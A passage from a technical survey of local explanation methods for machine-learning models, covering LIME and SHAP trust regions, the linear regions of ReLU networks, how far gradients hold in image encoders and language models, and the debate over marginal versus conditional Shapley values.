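A box that truly satisfies the threshold always passes, but a bad box can pass too. If a share p of the shell fails, then Q uniform samples all miss the failing part with probability (1 − p)^Q, which is at most e^(−Qp). With 1,000 queries, this probability is about 0.00004 if p is 1%, but 99.9% if p is one in a million. The theorem has the same form, with a tolerance for boxes that only just fail. The other two strategies replace p with the failure rate around a well-chosen centre. The guarantee is therefore strong only if failures are not too rare. Since p is unknown, Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the fidelities they have sampled, but if those samples all missed a small region of failures,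 the estimate will miss it too.

In their synthetic test, the function had a slope of 1 in every feature around the origin, and the surrogate had a slope of 0.75. In the corner of a box of half-width w, the errors of all d features add up to 0.25dw, so with θ = 0.75 the correct half-width is 1/d. With ten features and ten queries per box, the adaptive search returned 0.142 on average, wider than the correct 0.1. With 10,000 queries, all three strategies came close to 1/d for every d up to 10,000. At d = 10,000 they took between 5 and 113 seconds, while a search built on an existing optimisation toolbox took over an hour.

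The accuracy at 10,000 features is less impressive than it looks. With that many features, a box twice the correct width fails only near a few corners, where almost all the features are far from x in the same direction, and random samples will practically never land there. The search still stopped near 1/d, probably because of how it sets the ceiling. It uses the smallest coordinate of a failing sample that exceeds the last certified width, and with thousands of features that coordinate is tiny. When Dhurandhar and colleagues used the average or the largest such coordinate instead, the search overestimated the width in high dimensions.

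A limit on how fast f can change gives a guarantee without any queries. Suppose f never changes by more than l per unit of distance, the surrogate is linear with coefficients α, and the two agree at x. Then the error is at most 1 − θ at every point within a distance

(1 − θ) / (‖α‖ + l)

of x, because neither function can move far enough to open a larger gap. For the cubic near 0, both l and ‖α‖ are 3, so the guaranteed distance is 0.25/6, or 0.04. That is certain but only a fifteenth of the true 0.63.

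On real images and tables, LIME's trust regions were usually much wider than SHAP's. SHAP typically matches the model exactly at x and then loses accuracy quickly, while LIME often starts with a small error that grows slowly. For one credit application, LIME's fidelity was only 0.87 at x, but it stayed above 0.75 over a wider region than SHAP's did. For another, LIME's fidelity was already below 0.75 at x, so LIME had no trust region, while SHAP had one. Which method holds farther from x therefore depends on how much error the user accepts.

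Wide regions also let one explanation serve several inputs. On HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications with 23 features, Dhurandhar and colleagues could cover the data with about a tenth as many LIME explanations and less than a fifth of the queries. They counted an application as covered if the 60% of its features that LIME ranked highest fell inside the box. They also computed new explanations for applications inside and outside a region and compared them with the certified one. The top five features overlapped by 85% inside and 77% outside. The difference is in the expected direction but small, so an explanation doesn't suddenly become useless outside its region.

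A box in input space contains many inputs that never occur. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest drawing the box in the compressed space of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress data into a few numbers and reconstruct the data from them. The box would then curve with the data when mapped back to input space, although they did not test this.

### From known data to unseen inputs

Some methods avoid artificial samples by fitting every local surrogate to the same set of real inputs, giving more weight to those near x. As the neighbourhood shrinks, it contains fewer of these inputs, and a surrogate fitted to only three or four may fit them perfectly and still fail on the next one. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020) proved a bound on this kind of overfitting in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*.

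They first changed the usual measure of fidelity. Ordinarily one draws a real input, perturbs it, and tests its surrogate on the perturbed copy, which may be off-manifold. Li and colleagues test on a real input x the surrogate fitted around a nearby point x′:

M = E[(f(x) − gₓ′(x))²],

where x comes from the data distribution and x′ from a neighbourhood of x. Every test then takes place at a realistic input. This matters for networks in particular, because their behaviour away from the training data can be erratic, and a surrogate that tries to match it there may fit the real data worse.

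For m fitting inputs, the bound has the form

M on new data ≤ M on the fitting data + O(ρ · R · ln m).

R measures how flexible the simple models are, and for linear formulas it typically shrinks like 1/√m, where m is the number of inputs. The factor ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap, and ranges from 1 if they all coincide to √m if none overlap. With 10,000 inputs, ρ lies between 1 and 100. At the upper end it cancels the benefit of more data, because each simple model has almost nothing to learn from except its own input.

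Narrowing the neighbourhood therefore makes the bound's first term smaller and its second term larger. In experiments with neural networks on several regression datasets, Li and colleagues found widths at which ρ grew only like m^0.2, which is about 6 for 10,000 inputs, without a sharp rise in error. Error on the fitting data always rose with width, but error on new data fell over part of the range. A neighbourhood chosen only for its fit to known data will thus tend to be too small.

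The theorem assumes that the network and the neighbourhoods were fixed using other data. It also covers only the average over all explained inputs, so an individual explanation may be much worse. Li and colleagues note that for high-dimensional data such as images, practical neighbourhoods may hardly overlap, which makes the bound trivial.

### Does the stated reason settle the outcome?

People often read a local explanation as a rule. If a bank tells an applicant that their loan was approved because of high income and low debt, the applicant will expect others with high income and low debt to get loans too. Fidelity doesn't directly measure whether that expectation holds, so Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) distinguish fidelity error from relevance error.

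In their setting, each feature is a condition coded as +1 if it holds and −1 if it doesn't, and f lies between −1 and 1. An explanation is a list of weights w, at most k of them non-zero, that reproduces the network's output exactly at x, so w·x = f(x). With the loss ℓ(a, b) = (a − b)²/4, the two errors are

relevance error = E[ℓ(f(z), f(x)) | w·z = w·x],

fidelity error = E[ℓ(w·z, f(z))].

The fidelity error covers all neighbours of x, while the relevance error covers only inputs z that get the same score from the explanation as x does. The relevance error measures how far the network's outputs for those inputs differ from f(x). For a yes-or-no decision, it is the share of those inputs that get the other answer. If x is an approved applicant and 2% of applicants with the same income and debt conditions are refused, the relevance error is 0.02.

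Suppose a network approves loans for everyone with a high income and for half of those with a low income, chosen on grounds unrelated to income. If half of the neighbours have a low income, the explanation "high income" has a relevance error of 0, because every neighbour with a high income is approved. Its fidelity error is 0.25, because it predicts refusal for every neighbour with a low income and is wrong about half of them. A search for the highest fidelity could miss this explanation, even though it is a reliable reason for the approval.

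In the other direction there is a guarantee. Koriche and colleagues draw neighbours by flipping each feature independently, with a parameter σ that makes flips rarer as it grows. They prove that

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ × fidelity error.

On inputs with w·z = w·x, the explanation outputs f(x), so the two losses are identical there. These inputs have a total probability of at least (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k), the chance that none of the k features in the explanation flips. The fidelity error therefore includes at least that share of the relevance error, and the rest of it can't be negative, so the relevance error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the fidelity error. For five features, this factor is 32 when all inputs are equally likely, 4.8 at σ = 1 and 1.3 at σ = 3. A low fidelity error is therefore good evidence of a low relevance error in a tight neighbourhood, but poor evidence in a wide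 one.

The bound is useful because minimising relevance error directly is infeasible at scale. Koriche and colleagues prove that for neural networks the problem is NP^PP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a search in which checking each candidate requires counting over exponentially many inputs. They instead minimise fidelity error and require the explanation to match the network at x. LIME does not require this match, and its explanations systematically missed f(x) in their experiments. As a result, LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error than their methods, but its relevance error was consistently higher.

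### What non-linear surrogates gain

A surrogate that can bend should stay accurate over a larger region than a straight line. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) tested this in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* with splines, which are sums of hinge functions such as max(0, x − t), each of which bends at a point t. They also sampled directly from a ball around x instead of reweighting distant samples. Across five tabular datasets and three types of model, the root mean squared difference between the surrogate and the model was 64.8% lower than LIME's.

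Much of that gain came from the sampling. LEMON, an earlier method with the same ball sampling but a linear surrogate, already cut LIME's error by 47%, and the splines reduced LEMON's error by a further 32%. The splines' ability to curve helps mostly in wider neighbourhoods. For a neural network trained on wine data, LEMON's error was 0.007 and the spline's 0.008 at a kernel width of 0.1, but at a width of 0.5 they were 0.142 and 0.051. The spline stays accurate farther from the input than the linear surrogate does, but its error also grows with distance, reaching 0.203 at a width of 4.

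A decision tree can also serve as the surrogate. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) fit an ordinary tree to the perturbed copies, replace its sharp splits with gradual ones, and tune them by gradient descent. They explained a network with four hidden layers on eight datasets and measured R² on the perturbed copies. The softened tree beat the linear surrogate on seven of the datasets. For California house prices, R² was 0.297 with the linear surrogate, 0.890 with an ordinary tree, and 0.960 with the softened tree. For house prices in Ames, Iowa, the linear surrogate scored 0.865 and the softened tree 0.713, so a more flexible surrogate doesn't always fit better.

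A more flexible surrogate can also make explanations less repeatable. On images of handwritten digits, the similarity between explanations from repeated runs fell from 0.980 with the linear surrogate to 0.816 with the softened tree. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that some variation may help find a more faithful explanation, but a user who runs the method once can't tell whether they got that one.

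The higher fidelity belongs to the whole spline or tree, but readers often see only a list of feature scores. Shrestha and colleagues score each feature by adding up the coefficients of all the hinges that involve it, and Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compare their explanations as lists of feature scores. Such a list doesn't show where the surrogate bends, and those bends are what made it more accurate than a line. To benefit from the better fit, readers also need the hinge points or the tree's rules, which take longer to read than a list of weights.

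## Is a deep network really linear on small regions?

The hinge functions that make up a spline surrogate are also the building blocks of many deep networks. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) adds a constant, its bias, to a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units bends only where some unit switches between zero and positive output. Between the bends, the network is exactly a linear formula plus a constant, so every input there has a local explanation with no error.

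### Reading off the formula

A network with two hidden layers computes

f(x) = W₃ relu(W₂ relu(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

where the W's are matrices of weights and the b's are lists of biases. For a given input, some units are on (z is positive) and the others are off. If we fix that pattern, each relu simply multiplies the units that are on by 1 and the others by 0. With these ones and zeros on the diagonals of two matrices D₁ and D₂, the network becomes

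f(x) = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁x + c,

where c collects the terms that contain biases. For a network with a single output, the matrix product is one row with a weight for each input feature, and that row is the gradient of f at x.

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to work out by hand. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = relu(x₁ − x₂) + 3 relu(x₁ + x₂ − 2).

At (2, 1) both units are on, and f is 4x₁ + 2x₂ − 6. At (1, 0.5) only the first is on, and f is x₁ − x₂. Each formula is exact near its point, but increasing x₂ raises the output at the first point and lowers it at the second.

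The pattern of on and off units also determines where each formula applies. In the example, the first formula holds wherever x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 2. In a deeper network, once the first layer's pattern is fixed, the second layer's sums are also linear in x, so each of its units adds another linear inequality. The same is true of each later layer once the patterns before it are fixed. The inputs that share a pattern therefore form a convex shape with flat sides. Two neighbouring patterns occasionally give the same formula, for example when every unit in a later layer is off, so a linear region can consist of several of these shapes.

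### OpenBox

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) turns this calculation into an explanation method called OpenBox. It runs the network on each training input and records which units are on. For each new pattern, it multiplies out the matrices and stores the resulting formula with the inequalities that bound its region. The formula's weights explain the classification, and the inequalities explain why that formula applies to the input. In a classifier, the formula gives the class scores before the nonlinear final step that converts them to probabilities.

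Unlike LIME, OpenBox needs access to the network's weights, but it doesn't need perturbed copies of the input, a kernel width or a fitted surrogate. Chu and colleagues compared the two on small greyscale pictures of clothing, using networks with ten hidden units. OpenBox reproduced every prediction exactly. LIME's surrogates were far off when the network had to tell coats from pullovers, and some of their outputs fell outside the range from 0 to 1.

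Ten units allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, but OpenBox found only 78 in the network that separated ankle boots from bags and 23 in the one that separated coats from pullovers. A network with 22 hidden units, trained on 20,000 points in the plane, used 266 of about 4.2 million possible patterns. The count also depends on how the network was trained. When Chu and colleagues required the weights to be sparse and non-negative, the 78 patterns for boots and bags fell to 3, and test accuracy stayed at 99.9%.

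They also compared the explanations of 600 test images with those of their nearest neighbours. For about half the images, the two explanations were identical because the image and its neighbour lay in the same region. For the other half, the network used a different formula for the neighbour, even though it had only ten hidden units. An OpenBox explanation is exact throughout its region, but that region may contain very little besides the input.

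### A sawtooth from twenty units

An extreme example needs only one input and two units per layer. Let

t(x) = 2 relu(x) − 4 relu(x − ½).

For x between 0 and ½, only the first unit is on, and t(x) = 2x. For x between ½ and 1, both are on, and t(x) = 2 − 2x. The graph is a tent that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the output stays between 0 and 1, so it can be the input to another copy of the same layer. Repeating the layer this way goes back to Telgarsky's *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015).

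As x moves from 0 to ½, the first layer's output rises from 0 to 1, so the second layer traces a complete tent. It traces another as the first layer's output comes back down. Each further layer doubles the number of tents and halves their width. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) gives the number of kinks after L layers as 2ᴸ − 1. Ten layers, with 20 units in all, produce 1,023 kinks and 1,024 straight pieces. Each layer multiplies the slope by 2 or −2, so every piece has a slope of +1,024 or −1,024.

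To explain the output at x = 0.3, we follow the input through the layers. The successive values are 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 and so on, ending at 0.8. Five of the ten layers receive a value above ½ and contribute a factor of −2, so the slope is −1,024 and the local formula is

f(x) = 308 − 1,024x.

The linear formula from x = 0.3 is exact from x = 307/1,024 to x = 308/1,024, or roughly from 0.2998 to 0.3008. At x = 0.301, the slope has changed to +1,024, and the formula gives −0.224 instead of 0.224. At x = 0.4, it gives −101.6 instead of 0.4.

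The graph is symmetric about x = ½, so the least-squares line over the whole interval has slope 0 and height ½, and it accounts for none of the variation. A LIME-style fit on a smaller window has the same problem. There are about a hundred pieces between 0.25 and 0.35, and the best line there has a slope below 0.3 in absolute value. As with the cubic, the fitted slope depends on the width of the window.

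Each of the 1,024 local explanations is exact on its own piece, but none describes the whole function. Averaging their slopes gives zero, as it did for x². The function has a short description, "apply the tent map ten times", but this is not a list of feature weights.

### How many regions a network can have

Depth produces so many pieces because each layer can fold its input space, so that several separate parts land on the same values. Whatever the later layers compute then appears in every one of those parts. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, used this folding to prove a lower bound. Take a ReLU network with d inputs and L hidden layers, where layer i has nᵢ units and every nᵢ is at least d. With the best choice of weights, the number of linear regions is at least

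(∏ ⌊nᵢ/d⌋ᵈ) × Σ C(n_L, j),

where the product runs over the first L − 1 hidden layers, ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and the sum runs over j from 0 to d. A network with a single hidden layer has no folds to multiply, and its maximum is just the sum. No ReLU network with N hidden units can have more than 2ᴺ regions, since each region needs its own pattern.

The table applies these results to four networks.

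| Hidden units | Inputs | Largest possible number of regions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 20 | 1 | 21 |
| 10 layers of 2 | 1 | at least 1,536 |
| 1 layer of 80 | 2 | 3,241 |
| 10 layers of 8 | 2 | at least 2.5 trillion |

These results are about the best possible weights, which training may never find. The tent needs its kink in the middle of the incoming range and slopes steep enough for its output to fill that range again. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* shows that if each tent is half as high, stacking ten of them gives a single tent of height ½, with two pieces instead of 1,024. Each layer's output never exceeds ½, so it never goes past the next layer's kink.

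### How many regions trained networks have

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a sawtooth network, and most of its linear regions disappeared. Montúfar and colleagues had pointed out that a small enough change to the weights never reduces the number of regions. Any network with a huge number of regions is therefore surrounded by networks with at least as many, but such networks may still be very rare overall.

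Hanin and Rolnick then asked how many regions a network has on average when its weights and biases are random, as they are before training. Along a line through input space, the average is proportional to the number of units, regardless of depth. A unit adds a boundary each time its weighted sum crosses zero. To add many boundaries, the sum must cross zero many times, which requires very steep slopes or closely coordinated weights.

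Their second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019), extends the result to any number of inputs. For a network with N units and d inputs, the average number of on/off patterns per unit of volume, in a large enough cube, is at most

(TN)ᵈ / d! if N ≥ d, and 2ᴺ if N ≤ d.

The constant T depends on how steep the units' responses are and how tightly their biases cluster. Depth does not appear in the formula. The theorem does not cover networks that use the same weights in several places, as convolutional image networks do.

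The experiments suggest that training changes the number of linear regions little. Hanin and Rolnick trained a network with three layers of 32 units on handwritten digits and counted the regions along lines through the origin and a training image. The count stayed close to 96, or one per unit, throughout training. By Montúfar and colleagues' bound, the same layers with the best weights could produce at least 33,792 regions on such a line. Even when the network was trained to memorise random labels, which should favour a very jagged function, the count rose only slightly.

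These small numbers apply to lines and planes. Each digit image has 784 pixels, far more than the network's 96 units, so for the full input space the theorem gives only the already known limit of 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸, regions. The total could still be enormous. For local explanations, though, the distance from an input to the edge of its region matters more than the total number of regions.

### How large the regions are near real data

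Hanin and Rolnick also measured that distance for networks trained on the digits. Throughout training, the average stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N, where N is the number of units, so doubling the number of units roughly halves the distance. Training images, test images and random points gave similar results. The distances for individual inputs varied over many orders of magnitude, so a network's average is a poor estimate of how far any one explanation holds.

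The training method also affects the linear regions. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) compared four ways of training a network on the two interlocking crescents. The ordinary classifier had the most regions, and a model trained by self-distillation, in which a network learns from its own outputs, had the largest regions on average. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, found that different optimisation techniques produce completely different regions even when the networks are about equally accurate. The boundaries therefore depend partly on how the network was trained, so an exact local formula describes that particular network more than the task it learned.

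A formula can stay approximately right outside its region if the neighbouring formulas are similar. Zhang and Wu found that the gradient changes little from one region to the next. However, *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), an earlier paper on untrained networks, reports that small differences in the input can change the gradient greatly. It also reports that the correlation between gradients falls exponentially with depth in plain networks, but much more slowly in networks with connections that skip layers.

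Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, measured how far from an input the gradient still predicts the response of modern image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They tested seven trained encoders on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Most of these encoders have smooth units instead of ReLUs and so have no exactly linear regions, but the same test works for both. From each photograph, they took increasingly large steps in 2,048 random directions and compared the encoder's response with the gradient's prediction. They recorded the first step size at which the average squared length of the response was off by more than about 10%, or its average cosine with the prediction fell below 0.9.

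The median distance at which the linear prediction failed ranged from 0.05 to 0.31 grey levels, depending on the encoder. A grey level is one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, here averaged over all the pixels. Rounding brightness to whole numbers, as ordinary image files do, introduces an error of about 0.29 grey levels. In six of the seven encoders, the linear prediction therefore typically fails for changes smaller than the rounding error. It fails even sooner in the direction in which the encoder is most sensitive, where the median for four encoders was at or below 0.0066 grey levels, the smallest step tested.

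Szymkowiak and colleagues also tracked the gradient's prediction along the path in four of the encoders. On a scale where 1 means no change from the starting prediction and 0 means no relation to it, agreement was below 0.5 from about 0.3 grey levels onward in three encoders and from 0.6 onward in the fourth. Beyond 1 to 2.7 grey levels, it was below 0.1. Two photographs that look the same to a person can therefore have almost unrelated gradients. This is compatible with Zhang and Wu's result if a step of one grey level crosses many regions, each with a slightly different formula from the one before.

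Training shortened the median distance from 13.2 grey levels to 0.12 for one encoder and from 6.9 to 0.16 for another. Training networks to resist deliberately misleading changes to their inputs did not lengthen the distance, though such training might be expected to make the networks smoother.

Random directions lead almost entirely off the data manifold, so these figures don't show how far the gradient holds for changes that a real photograph could undergo. Restricting the steps to smooth, large-scale changes in brightness made little difference, with medians still between 0.07 and 0.40 grey levels, though smooth random patterns are not natural changes either.

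Two further tests used complete classifiers. DeepFool, a method for finding small changes that alter a classifier's decision, takes a step that would be just large enough to change the label if the network were linear. The first step changed the label in only 8.5% to 39.4% of images, depending on the network. ODIN, a method for detecting unusual images, moves each pixel value once by 0.357 grey levels, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. The score moved in the direction the gradient predicted in at least 97.8% of images, but typically by only 31% to 64% of the predicted amount.

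Small networks trained on simple pictures are easier to approximate linearly. In a network trained on handwritten digits, *Neural Expansion* (2026) found that the cosine similarity between the linear prediction and the true output stayed above 0.95 up to a distance of about 0.4 in the most sensitive directions and 1.2 in the least sensitive. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, those distances are about 3.6 and 11 grey levels per pixel. Cosine similarity ignores errors in length, so this test is more lenient in one respect than the test on photographs, but the gap between the two results is large.

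### Exact linear maps of language models

Current language models have no linear regions to read off. Their units are smooth, and each layer also rescales its input and uses attention, which mixes information between tokens in proportions that depend on the tokens themselves. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, nevertheless rewrites a complete run of such a model as a linear map for one input. The trick is to write each non-linear step as a product in which one factor is linear in that step's input, then hold the other factors at the values they had during the run:

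- Normalisation divides a list of numbers by the square root of its variance. Golden treats the variance as a constant.
- In Llama 3, each feed-forward layer multiplies a linear function of its input by a gate, a non-linear function of the same input. Golden holds the gate fixed.
- Attention multiplies a linear function of the tokens by a table of mixing proportions. Golden keeps the proportions fixed, as attribution graphs also do.

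Every remaining step is linear, and these models add no biases. The output is therefore a sum of matrices times embeddings,

y = Σ Jᵢxᵢ,

with one matrix Jᵢ for each input token. In Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix has 3,072 rows and columns. Across several families of models, the sum reproduced the model's output with a relative error of about one in a million.

That precision is much more limited than OpenBox's. OpenBox's formula matches both the value and the slope of the network throughout a region, while a frozen formula is guaranteed to match only the value, at the single point where it was frozen. For example, freezing one factor of x² = x · x at x = 3 gives 3x. This has the correct value of 9 at x = 3, but at x = 4 it gives 12 instead of 16. Even at x = 3, its slope is 3, while the slope of x² is 6.

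Matching one output is also a weak test of a matrix. For a single token, the matrix has to reproduce only 3,072 output values but has about 9.4 million entries, so many other matrices would match equally well. Which matrix the method produces depends on what is held fixed. In the feed-forward layers, freezing the factor that Golden leaves free and keeping part of the gate linear instead would give the same output but generally a different matrix.

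Golden says that the matrices are nearly exact only for the input that produced them, are "extremely different" a short distance away, and need recomputing for every sequence. Golden adds that short distances matter less for language models, because real inputs consist of whole tokens and never fall between them. This is a reasonable answer to objections about tiny changes, but the next real prompt is usually much farther away. Changing a single word can alter the attention proportions, gates and normalisation in every layer, and the old matrices contain no information about how these will change.

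The matrices can still be informative about the run they came from, because they are built from the model's own weights. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden found that a few directions accounted for most of each matrix's effect. Many of these corresponded to words such as "bridge", "Marin" and "most", and "most" was the word the smaller Llama predicted. Golden also took a matrix from the middle of a model for the phrase "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into the processing of other prompts. One model then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge". In this small pilot, the matrix carried the content of its own prompt into the new one, so it did not describe what the model would have done with the new prompt on its own.

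Single layers are more regular than whole models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that the ordinary gradient of one layer predicts its response to small changes with an error of about 5%. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports that, at a given layer, the gradients for different inputs mostly push the output along similar directions. But that comparison ignores whether the push is forwards or backwards, and which changes in the input cause it. In the sawtooth network, each layer's slope has the same size at every input and differs only in sign, yet ten such layers produce 1,024 linear pieces.

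## Should an explanation use inputs that never occur?

Training data contain almost no information about a network's slopes off the data manifold, yet most explanation methods depend on them. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the explanations wrong. The best-known version of this dispute is about SHAP.

### What the data leave open

Suppose a table lists the same measurement twice, so that x₁ = x₂ in every real record. Take two models,

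f = x₁ and g = x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂),

where c is any number. The bracket is zero for every real record, so no test on real data can tell f from g. Their gradients are (1, 0) and (1 + c, −c). With c = 10, the gradient of g is (11, −10), and x₂ seems to lower the output steeply. With c = −1, g is simply x₂, and x₁ has no effect at all.

The two gradients have the same component along the line x₁ = x₂, where real records lie, because raising both features by one unit raises f by 1 and g by (1 + c) − c = 1. The data determine only this tangent part of the gradient, which is (½, ½) for both models. The normal part is (½, −½) for f and (½ + c, −½ − c) for g.

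When a linear model is trained by gradient descent, each update is a weighted sum of real records, so it moves the weights along the diagonal and leaves the part perpendicular to the diagonal at its random initial value. Two people who train on the same table can therefore get opposite signs for the weight on x₂, even though their models make identical predictions for real records. A penalty on large weights, which is common in training, would shrink the perpendicular part towards zero and give each feature a weight of ½.

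Anders, Pasliev and colleagues prove the general version in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020). If the data lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface in a D-dimensional space, any smooth function on that surface can be extended to a smooth function on the whole space with any chosen slopes in the D − d normal directions, as long as those slopes vary smoothly from point to point. All such extensions match the original function on the surface, but the only slopes they must share there are the d tangent ones. If ImageNet photographs have 43 dimensions, the highest of the estimates by Pope and colleagues, the data fix 43 of the gradient's 150,528 components, or about 0.03%. People have used this freedom to build models whose explanations misrepresent what drives their decisions.

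The theorem shows that such functions exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. Real data also never lie exactly on a surface. If measurement error makes x₂ differ from x₁ by about 0.01, g with c = 10 differs from f by about 0.1 on real records, and a large enough dataset would reveal the difference. In practice, real data do constrain the slopes normal to the surface, but only weakly.

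### Why explanation methods leave the data

To measure the effect of x₁ on its own, a method has to change x₁ and hold x₂ fixed. If the two always agree in real records, every such change produces a record that never occurs. The same problem affects any method that alters strongly correlated features separately. For example, SHAP can keep some pixels of a handwritten digit and fill in the others from a different digit.

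In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) argue against relying on inputs that never occur. They mainly criticize permutation importance, which measures how much a model's error rises when one column of the dataset is shuffled. They point out that if a model uses both gender and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status would test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

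Hooker and Mentch tested the method on data from a known formula with ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first five features each had a coefficient of 1, the sixth had no effect, and the other four had coefficients from 0.5 to 1.5. With 2,000 records and independent features, the method ranked the features correctly for random forests, small neural networks and linear models. They then gave x₁ and x₂ a correlation of 0.9. For the forests and networks, the method ranked these two above x₃, x₄ and x₅, which have the same coefficient, and often above x₉, whose coefficient is 1.2. For the linear models, it still ranked all ten correctly.

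The shuffled records were equally unrealistic for all three types of model, so shuffling alone can't explain the errors. A linear model has the same slope everywhere and extends correctly into regions without data, while forests and networks have to extrapolate. In a smaller test, the outcome depended only on x₁, but x₂ was correlated with x₁. The data formed a narrow band along the diagonal of a square, but the shuffled points filled the whole square. In the empty corners, some trees in a forest based their predictions on training points from one end of the band and others on points from the other end. As a result, the forest's output changed with x₂, which made x₂ seem important. Neural networks failed differently. A set of 100 networks trained on data of this kind gave widely varying predictions away from the band.

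Hooker and Mentch recommend three ways to avoid extrapolation: drawing new values of a feature that fit the record's other features, retraining the model without the feature, or retraining it with the feature's values shuffled. All three need another model, either of the outcome or of the features. They also measure something different, namely what a feature adds once the others are known. For a linear model, the importance under the first method is proportional to the variance that remains in a feature when the others are fixed. For two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9, 19% of the variance remains. If x₁ and x₂ are exact copies, the importance of each is zero, even if together they determine the output. Hooker and Mentch therefore advise removing correlated features in pairs as well as one at a time.

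The choice also matters on real data. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation importance but low when they retrained the model with the temperature column shuffled. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) also reject unrestricted shuffling and propose three replacements that reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

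Permutation importance describes a model over a whole dataset, while gradients and LIME explain individual predictions. These local methods can also be affected by extrapolation. LIME's samples can be far from any real record, and even an exact gradient at a real record includes slopes that the data don't determine, in directions normal to the data manifold. Hooker and Mentch are therefore too generous when they write that gradients and LIME, which examine the model close to real inputs, do not suffer from extrapolation.

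### Two versions of SHAP

SHAP has to decide what the model would output if it knew only some of the features. Call the known features S and their values x_S. There are two common definitions of this value:

marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Marginal sampling fills in the missing features from randomly chosen records, regardless of the known features. Conditional sampling uses only records that match the known features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods give the same result if the features are independent, but generally produce different Shapley values.

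The duplicated measurement shows the difference. Suppose x₁ = x₂ in every record, both average 0, and we want to explain f = x₁ for a record in which both are 4.

| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 4 | 4 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 4 |
| both | 4 | 4 |

Under marginal sampling, learning x₂ never changes the value, so x₁ gets a credit of 4 and x₂ gets 0. Under conditional sampling, x₂ = 4 implies x₁ = 4, so whichever feature comes first gets the full 4 and the other adds nothing. Averaging over both orders gives each feature 2, although f never uses x₂.

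*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the marginal score in a linear model as the feature's coefficient times its distance from its average. For the model g with c = 10, the marginal scores are therefore 44 for x₁ and −40 for x₂, although g makes the same predictions as f on every real record. The conditional scores are still 2 and 2. Marginal SHAP distinguishes between models that make the same predictions on real data, and conditional SHAP credits features that the model ignores.

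### The case for conditional sampling

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue that explanations should not use a network's outputs on inputs it was never trained to handle. Training does not constrain those outputs, so their average reveals little about how the network works.

Frye and colleagues checked this on artificial data with a known correct explanation. Each record had 20 features. In 99% of records, all 20 were noisy readings of the same hidden number, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite number. A forest-based detector found every outlier. An explanation of an outlier counted as correct only if those five features had the five highest scores. With marginal sampling, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when the noise was very low, and two thirds were wrong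 when its standard deviation was 0.15. Conditional sampling had a far lower error rate at every noise level.

Marginal sampling failed because it created outliers of its own. If the known features are readings of 0 and the missing ones come from a record whose hidden number is 1, the combination looks abnormal even if both records were normal. But the test favours conditional sampling, both because the correct answer concerns broken correlations in the data and because Frye and colleagues could sample from the exact conditional distribution, having generated the data.

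When f gives the true probability of the outcome, conditional scores also measure how informative each feature is, because the conditional value v(S) is then the probability of the outcome given the known features. To test this, Frye and colleagues trained a forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of these answers and computed how much accuracy each answer added on average. These gains agreed with the original forest's conditional scores, averaged over the data, but not with its marginal scores.

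### The case for marginal sampling

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reject conditional sampling because it can credit a feature that the model does not use. In their example, the model is f = x₁ and the two features, each either 0 or 1, are always equal.

One argument for using inputs that never occur separates the features of a person or object from the numbers entered into the model. Height and weight may be correlated in the world, but we can set the height entry to any number without changing the weight entry. The entries cause the output, and explaining the computation requires no other causal fact. If we set the known entries and let the others vary as they usually do, the expected output is the marginal value. Conditioning instead treats the known values as observed, so they change what we expect the others to be.

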